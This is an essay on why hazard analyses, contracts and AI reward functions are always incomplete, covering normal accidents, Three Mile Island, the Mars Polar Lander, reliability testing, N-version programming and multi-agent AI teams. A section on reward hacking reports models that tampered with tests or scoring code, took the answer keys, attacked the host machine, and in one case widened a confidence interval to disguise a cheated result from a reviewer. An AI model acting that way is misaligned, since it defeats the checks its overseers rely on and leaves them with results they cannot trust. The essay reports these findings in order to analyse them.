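The halfway figures exclude some optional features that the ministry later dropped. Even so, each contractor had missed many hazards that the other had found. Hazards that only one contractor listed included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation. By the end, the estimate was that each contractor had found 85 to 88 percent of all the hazards and that their combined lists lacked only about one.

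These figures depend on the auditors' judgment about which entries meant the same thing. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. Some differences also arose because the designs had different hazards, which makes the estimate too high.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, which is the more worrying error. The formula assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In the example with 40 hazards, suppose there are 20 more that neither team would ever consider because of their shared training. Both lists and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the teams have now missed 24 hazards instead of 4. The same error occurs to a lesser degree when some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone to find, because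 the obvious ones increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

The two contractors could easily have missed the same hazards, since both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Accident records offer a more independent check. Caseley and colleagues summarize a 1985 study in which the safety researcher Suokas found that HAZOP had identified 71 percent of the hazards in accident reports, well below the contractors' 85 to 88 percent. The systems were different, so the comparison is loose, but a gap in this direction is what we would expect if the contractors had missed the same hazards. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

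Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, set the standard that an analyst should know which types of hazard remain uninvestigated. The overlap method does not meet this standard because it estimates how many hazards are missing without identifying any of them.

### Incomplete contracts

People are also bad at listing what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. *Generating Objectives* also reports similar results from a strategic decision at a high-tech firm.

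Economists and legal scholars know a version of this problem from contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do and what it would receive in every possible circumstance. Real contracts always leave many circumstances out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise seems clear, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

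Some gaps in a contract result from bounded rationality, since the people drafting it cannot think of every circumstance that will matter. Other gaps are deliberate. A term for a rare event may cost too much to write, a court may be unable to verify whether the event happened, or the parties may prefer to renegotiate when they know more.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to an AI system's reward function, the rule that defines the system's goal by assigning a value to what it does. They conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable," and that designers should plan for them, as economists do with contracts.

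In an example from AI safety research, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training. Later somebody puts a vase in the robot's path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't include a penalty for breaking vases. A person hired to move boxes would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't cover it, because they know that the law and ordinary decency fill gaps in a contract and expect to be blamed for breaking things.

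A general rule against disturbing the surroundings would save the vase but fail in other cases. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case the vase shouldn't matter. Or the patients might regard the vase as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robot will need some way to consult human norms as situations arise.

The comparison with contracts also suggests that a more precise reward can make matters worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have shown that a fixed salary may work better for the school. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car less considerate toward other drivers.

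### Pursuing a goal with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically what happens when a capable machine pursues an incomplete goal. In the paper's model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world, but the machine's goal includes only J of them, where J is less than L. All the attributes compete for limited resources. The machine raises its score as far as it can, and the attributes left out of its goal don't affect that score.

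Their example is a service that recommends content to people with limited attention. Its total value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Limited resources require that A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The designers reward only A and B, because these are easier to measure. Suppose A and B start at 1 and stay equal, C and D start at 7 and stay equal, and nothing can fall below zero.

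| | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Machine's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine improves things, because the service had been neglecting revenue and engagement. After the middle row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain. Someone watching only the machine's score would see steady improvement throughout.

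The loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. It can be much larger when an omitted attribute has no such floor. Suppose two goods share 2 units of a resource, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of the amount it receives. With 1 unit each, the total value is 0. A machine that counts only the first good will keep taking from the second. When the second has 0.01 units left, the first has gained about 0.7 in value and the second has lost about 4.6. The second good's loss grows without limit as its share approaches zero, while the first good's gain never exceeds 0.7.

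The theorem generalizes this to cases where, for any level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or leads to a bad state, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, a machine that fully optimizes any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push total value below any given level, regardless of which attributes the designers included.

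The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the machine optimizes without limit and that nobody ever changes its goal. In the first example, the designers would have been happy with their incomplete goal if the machine had stopped at the middle row. The model also assumes that every attribute competes with every other, but in practice a designer may leave out something that the machine would not affect anyway. The result is best read as a warning about powerful optimization, and it does not imply that every incomplete goal ends badly.

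### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on its specified goal in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known early case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The program learned to spin in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

Current language models do this in much more serious work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code for programming and AI research tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on, but newer models still found loopholes it had missed. METR reports that some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others got hold of the answers used to check their work.

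Unlike the box-carrying robot, which knows nothing about vases, these models could tell what their users wanted, and they disavowed such strategies when asked about them. This complicates the comparison with contracts, because a model can evidently describe a human norm and still break it. Adding the missing term to the instructions may not help much either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a METR test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original instructions and 95 percent when the instructions also asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. A likely explanation is that the model's habits came from its training, where the rewards lacked that term, and one added sentence was too weak to change them.

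The problem persisted into 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models for shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

More capable agents have more ways to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent able to write and run code has many new opportunities to solve a task in unintended ways. The cheating that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, observed included searching the internet for solutions and attacking the computer the model was running on. A designer who wants to forbid every shortcut therefore has to extend the list each time the system gains a new tool. More capable models do not necessarily cheat more, though.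 UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability in one of its evaluations, and concluded that training methods make a large difference.

Sometimes the unwanted behavior is too odd for anyone to have listed. MIRI recounts that several models became fixated on mischievous creatures. OpenAI found that a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training, was giving higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and their answers were then used to train new models.

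### Adding the missing item later

One could reply that designers don't need a complete list at the start, because they can watch the system, notice what they left out, and add it. Much of engineering works this way, often well. When a car fails for an unlisted reason, the driver loses some time, and a mechanic finds the cause, which can then be added to the list. The problems with the spinning boat and the goblins were also easy to see and did little damage.

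Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in theory. In a second version of their model, a person revises the goal at regular intervals so that it names the attributes that matter most at that moment. Each step then makes the world better, at least until the most important attributes matter equally. But the machine must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, it must not interfere with the revisions, and it must not damage omitted attributes for no gain. Without that last condition, people can only rule out a loss by switching the machine off immediately.

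People can revise a goal only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Reward hacking can hide the evidence because it often corrupts the score that people rely on. METR's report mentions a case from one of Anthropic's safety documents in which an agent widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution look plausible to a human reviewer. Evidence can also arrive late without any deception. According to Slovic and colleagues, the insecticide DDT was in widespread use before scientists had considered that it might have side effects.

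Some omissions are easy to see, but people discover them only through a disaster, when what they learn can protect later systems but not the one that failed. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate the probability of failure. Idaho's Teton Dam collapsed this way in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed its engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the many problems they met during construction.

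## How working parts combine into failures nobody planned for

A list of everything that can go wrong with each part of a system leaves out how the parts can affect one another. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 20 working weeks for the pairs and 13 years for the groups of three. With 1,000 parts, there are about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless because most parts never affect each other, but designers have to choose which ones to examine, and they naturally choose those they already suspect.

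### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents of this kind however careful people are. His theory depends on two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Tight coupling means there is little slack between parts, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

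A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a university as complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can replace an absent one and administrators can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If part of it fails, nobody can stop the rest from failing, but what happened is easy to understand. A chemical plant is often both complex and tightly coupled. It may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one, and operators cannot easily pause the process.

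Perrow's argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing in a system is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes.
2. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as alarms and backup equipment, against the failures they expect.
3. In an interactively complex system, two or more failures, perhaps quite small, will occasionally combine in a way that no designer or training course anticipated. The combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
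4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators work out what is happening.
5. A system with both properties will therefore have such an accident eventually, even if everyone tries hard to prevent it.

Perrow calls this kind of failure a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility of such accidents is built into the system, though he accepts that they are rare. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. Any one plant will probably never have the accident, but 400 such plants have about a 63 percent chance of at least one accident among them over 25 years.

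The theory also implies a dilemma about who should be in control. A tightly coupled system needs fast, central decisions, because only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But if the system is also complex, decisions should be left to the operators closest to the equipment, who have the best chance of understanding an odd combination of small failures. Perrow found no clear way to do both.

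### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident on March 28, 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The generators remove heat from the reactor by making steam, so without that water the reactor's own cooling water began to heat up. Backup lines should have supplied the generators, but closed valves had put both lines out of service, according to a bulletin the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued that April. According to the UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers, someone had failed to reset a valve after a test a few days earlier.

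As the cooling water heated up, it expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to let some of the water out. It should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out of the reactor. Pumps automatically added replacement water. The operators then had to work out what was happening from their instruments.

| What the operators saw | What they concluded | What was true |
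|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's indicator light was off | The valve had closed | The controls had sent the valve a signal to close, but it was still open |
| The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure, was high | Water covered the reactor core | Water was surging into the pressurizer on its way out through the open valve, and the core was losing water |
| Many alarms were sounding at once | No single clear cause | The reactor was losing its cooling water |

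The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the valve's actual position or showed the water level in the core. The operators believed that the system had too much water, so they cut back the replacement flow as they had been trained to do, which made the accident worse. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived realized what was wrong. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held.

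Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Engineers had added the indicator light as a safety improvement after the same valve stuck open during startup tests. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

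Before the accident, the stuck valve, the light and the misleading pressurizer level were one combination among a huge number. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam in the cooling system could make the level reading misleading. A skeptic could still call this an ordinary design mistake. IChemE lists poor instrumentation among the root causes and points out that a command to close does not confirm that a valve has closed. A sensor on the valve might well have ended the confusion within minutes. But each gap was easy to close only once someone knew about it.

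### Accidents without a broken part

The indicator light at Three Mile Island worked, showing what its designers had wired it to show. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has built a different account of accidents around cases like this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on failures, although parts can also interact unsafely when all of them are working.

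Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, distinguishes failures from accidents. A part or system fails when it cannot do what its specification says under the specified conditions. An accident is a loss that the people involved consider unacceptable. Some failures harm no one, and people can be hurt even when every part meets its specification, so more reliable parts do not guarantee a safer system.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A plant's designers specify what it must produce and also set constraints, such as that it must not explode. An accident happens when the equipment, software, operators and managers together fail to enforce a constraint. This can happen even if no part broke, so an investigator asks why nothing kept the system within its limits. Leveson's procedure for finding such problems in advance is called STPA.

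Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is a good test of this account. On December 3, 1999, it stopped transmitting as planned just before entering the Martian atmosphere, and it never made contact again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, which managed the mission, traces the loss to software that probably shut down the landing engines too early. The review board had little doubt about this explanation, but the lander sent no data during its descent, so other causes remain possible.

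Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software stopped them as soon as any one sensor gave two "touchdown" readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 meters up, and the jolt usually made the sensors give a false signal. In tests, these signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two readings in a row.

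One requirement seemed to deal with this. The software was not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. Another requirement told the programmers to start reading the sensors well before then, because sudden increases in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions. As JPL reconstructs it, the two combined badly:

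1. The legs unfolded, and the software read the false signal and stored "touchdown" in its memory.
2. The false signal ended, but the stored value stayed, because the program lacked the line of code that would have cleared it.
3. At 40 meters, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signal was long over, so every sensor passed.
4. The software now had a healthy sensor, a stored touchdown and permission to act, so it stopped the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour).

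Engineers had several chances to catch this problem. When they carried the requirements over from the system document to the software document, they left out the sentence about not using the sensor data early. A test on June 16, 1997, revealed the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors missed the code review two weeks later. In June 1998, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but incorrect wiring kept the software from receiving the sensors' signals. Technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test.

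A complete list of hazards would not have been enough either. Before the landing, a JPL team had listed a premature touchdown signal in its fault tree, but the contractor's description of the software convinced the team that the hazard was under control. The error was discovered when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines still stopped.

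The sensors behaved as their engineers knew they would, and the program arguably met every requirement in its own document, but it did not meet those in the system document. Whether "every part met its specification" therefore depends on which specification one reads. This is a weakness in Leveson's definition, because a failed part can count as a success if its specification is badly written. The definition is still useful here because it directs attention to the documents, where the knowledge was lost. The lander was also extremely tightly coupled, and nobody on Earth could see the fall, let alone interrupt it.

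### Objections to Perrow

Perrow's theory is hard to test because engineers cannot measure complexity and coupling and compare them with accident counts. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that Perrow defines both properties vaguely and gives each industry a single position on his chart, even though designs within an industry differ a great deal. Perrow's chart marks space missions as tightly coupled, for example, but engineers build spacecraft with very conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some positions from how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular.

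Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart predicts accident rates badly, but this objection is weakened by the fact that Perrow's theory is about one kind of accident. They point out that nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident and that airliners crash very rarely, yet Perrow places both among the most dangerous systems. Mining, which he rates as simpler, has killed many people. However, Perrow expects mines to have many accidents in which a single part fails, and he regards those as preventable. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as a dangerous industry that he rated safe, but his chart lists them among the complex and tightly coupled systems, separately from most manufacturing.

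That defense leaves the theory with less to explain. Perrow himself says that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents. In each, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes, and people have often found afterward that somebody had foreseen the disaster. Perrow considers ordinary failures vastly more common than system accidents. Pressure to produce more makes both more likely, since it increases the number of small failures that can combine.

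Perrow also changed his mind about how tightly coupled the world is. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 would set off a chain of failures. Programmers fixed most of the affected computers beforehand, and the failures that occurred stayed isolated. He concluded that his theory suits single systems, such as a reactor or an aircraft, better than the loose networks that connect them.

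The step from "possible" to "inevitable" is probably the weakest in Perrow's argument. It assumes that every added safeguard also adds complexity. Dulac and colleagues agree that this is often true of backup equipment. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling to give operators more time. Perrow shows that safeguards can backfire, but not that they must do so often enough to cancel their benefits.

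### Organizations with long safe records

In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts began to study organizations that do dangerous work but rarely have disasters, such as US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They called these high reliability organizations. They noticed that their members put safety first, looked for small problems, learned from mistakes and let the person with the most expertise decide in a crisis. If such habits can prevent system accidents, then Perrow was too pessimistic.

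Dulac and colleagues reply that the researchers mostly picked systems without the properties Perrow worried about. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers visited carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. They also reported that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work, which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity.

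Safety records can also mislead. Roberts suggested calling an organization highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues point out that almost any hazardous organization still in business would pass. A long safe record can be partly luck. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that were as dangerous as Bhopal's but did not become catastrophes because some other condition was missing, such as a nearby population or wind in the wrong direction.

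In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to settle the dispute with a harder case, the US nuclear weapons system. It has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, so it looks like a success for high reliability theory. According to Perrow, Sagan applied both theories to each of the system's accidents and near-accidents and found high reliability theory inadequate. The organizations often failed to learn from their accidents, and some lessons they did draw were counterproductive. Sagan attributed this to bounded rationality and to the interests of groups within the military, which at times put production pressure and bravado ahead of safety. In later work he argued that backup systems may do more harm than good.

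Leveson and colleagues object that the near-accidents could show either extraordinary luck or a robust system that stopped every one of them. That is a fair point about how close the country came to disaster, but a less convincing reply to Sagan's evidence on learning. High reliability theory holds that such organizations stay safe by learning from small failures, so evidence that one of them often did not learn counts against the theory however the near-accidents ended.

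### Teams of AI agents

Companies now run AI models in teams, and two 2026 studies measured what happens when individually capable models have to work together.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. In each team, a manager split a programming project into eight pieces and gave one each to eight coders, who could not message one another. One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

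These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. A second project, a news recommender, similarly had a limit on misinformation that conflicted with its target for views. The table shows how much less safe the teams' programs were than the single agents' programs. For sepsis, the measure is the share of cases caught, and for news, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

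| Model | Gap on sepsis (percentage points) | Gap on news (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. So a developer who knows how a model behaves alone, or even how a team of its copies behaves on one project, can predict little about how a team will behave on the next.

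Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole sepsis program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did these things less often. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for the three behaviors, which accounted for 84 percent of it. On the news project they accounted for only 16 percent, which could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviors without controlling them, so the percentages do not show that the behaviors caused the gap.

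A coder that stays within its own piece of the project is following instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents that ignore their boundaries can also be dangerous. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized the safety of the whole program. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document describing what safety required and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built from other companies' models may behave differently.

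In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. They tested 77 scenarios in four settings and compared the agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for a coordinator running the same model. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7 percent. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16.

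Timing also caused failures when personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip. One person made a special request, such as only a side dish. In 94 to 99 percent of the completed orders and bookings, the request had been sent to the agent that finalized them, but it had reached the text that agent was working from in only 47 to 67 percent by the time it finalized. Orders came out wrong even though sending and finalizing both worked. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honored 73 percent of the requests with the rule, compared with 46 percent in reruns without it.

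More communication did not always help. At a simulated clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 percent of cases without direct messages and about 70 percent with them. A coordinator was not always better either. With more explicit booking instructions, the teams that could message one another rose to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator, which had not received those instructions. This comparison favors the teams, but their improvement shows that much of their shortfall was avoidable.

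Agents can also fail together without communicating. Engineers who rely on several parts usually hope they will not all make the same mistake, but copies of one model are likely to. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning kept AI agents off the emptier of two roads, which left all of them worse off. People's habits varied more, and 129 of the 240 participants averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) traced a similar loss to identical inputs. Groups of nine agents left capacity unused after learning that it had increased. They wasted less when each agent's instructions contained a different random number than when all nine had the same one, although in two of the models the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate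 either way.

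## What tests can and cannot show before a system is used

Testers can run a system, watch what it does, and discover a fault that was missing from every hazard list. Testing can therefore make up for some of what designers fail to foresee, but only if a failure happens often enough to occur during the test. In the most dangerous systems, the failures people worry about should be far too rare to appear in a test.

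### Three billion hours

A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies for 30 years, or about 100 million hours, a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

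Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is then:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate λ is below one in a billion per hour needs a test that a worse system would pass at most 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, λt must be about 3. The system must therefore run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. Running 1,000 copies side by side shortens the test to about 340 years.

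In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies.

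Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how confident an observer can be after a shorter test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. An engineer may start with a more favorable opinion because of the design or the maker's record, but most of the final confidence then comes from that opinion rather than from the test.

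Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed the testing of one command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may take another long test to find.

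These figures are less discouraging for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs per second needs more than a million years of testing, but one that handles one input per day needs about 16 months. Faster computers have also made it possible to simulate very extensive testing, as Littlewood and Strigini accepted when they revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct.

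Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. These proofs could replace some testing, but only if they describe the program's surroundings accurately.

### Why backups do not simply multiply small probabilities

Since engineers cannot measure such low failure rates directly, they often calculate them from the failure rates of parts that have backups. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, explains the arithmetic. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, then two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided that their failures are independent. In general:

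P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

When one part fails, the probability that its backup also fails can be close to 1 if the same cause affects both. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown through volcanic ash. The engines restarted at a lower altitude, and the crew landed safely. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

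Parts can also fail together because the same people serviced them or because they share a design error. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same people serviced all three engines and left the seals out of every oil line. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after both of its guidance computers shut down. They ran the same software, which could not handle a large number.

A backup can make a system more dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one engine to fly. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of a disaster (an explosion or the loss of every engine) is about 2.8 percent. With four engines it is about 3.9 percent, because the two extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing every engine.

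### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

An identical copy of a program does not protect against a programming mistake, as Ariane 5 showed. Engineers have therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same requirements and the system acts on the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

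*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with a thoroughly tested reference program supplying the correct answers.

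Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those tests, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 tests would have had two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the corner of the angle can be either between the other two points or at one end. Faults that caused joint failures turned up at both universities, so local teaching is unlikely to explain them.

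Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on its own random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 1 input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1 in 100 of the hard inputs, or 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, which is a hundred times as often.

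Knight and Leveson had students write programs for one fairly small problem, and stressed that other programs might give different results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
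| Programs that never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The AI programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but still almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by measuring the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same tests.

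Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which two better ones could outvote. When two members of a group shared a mistake, the majority was wrong, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

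Testing a particular set of programs for joint failures takes almost as long as testing the whole system. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were 300 times higher, testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing, and could easily conclude that the programs were independent.

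### Doubt about the analysis itself

A calculated probability is also only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument in the safety study is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The study supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that disaster would then have a probability of one in a thousand. The total is:

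(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

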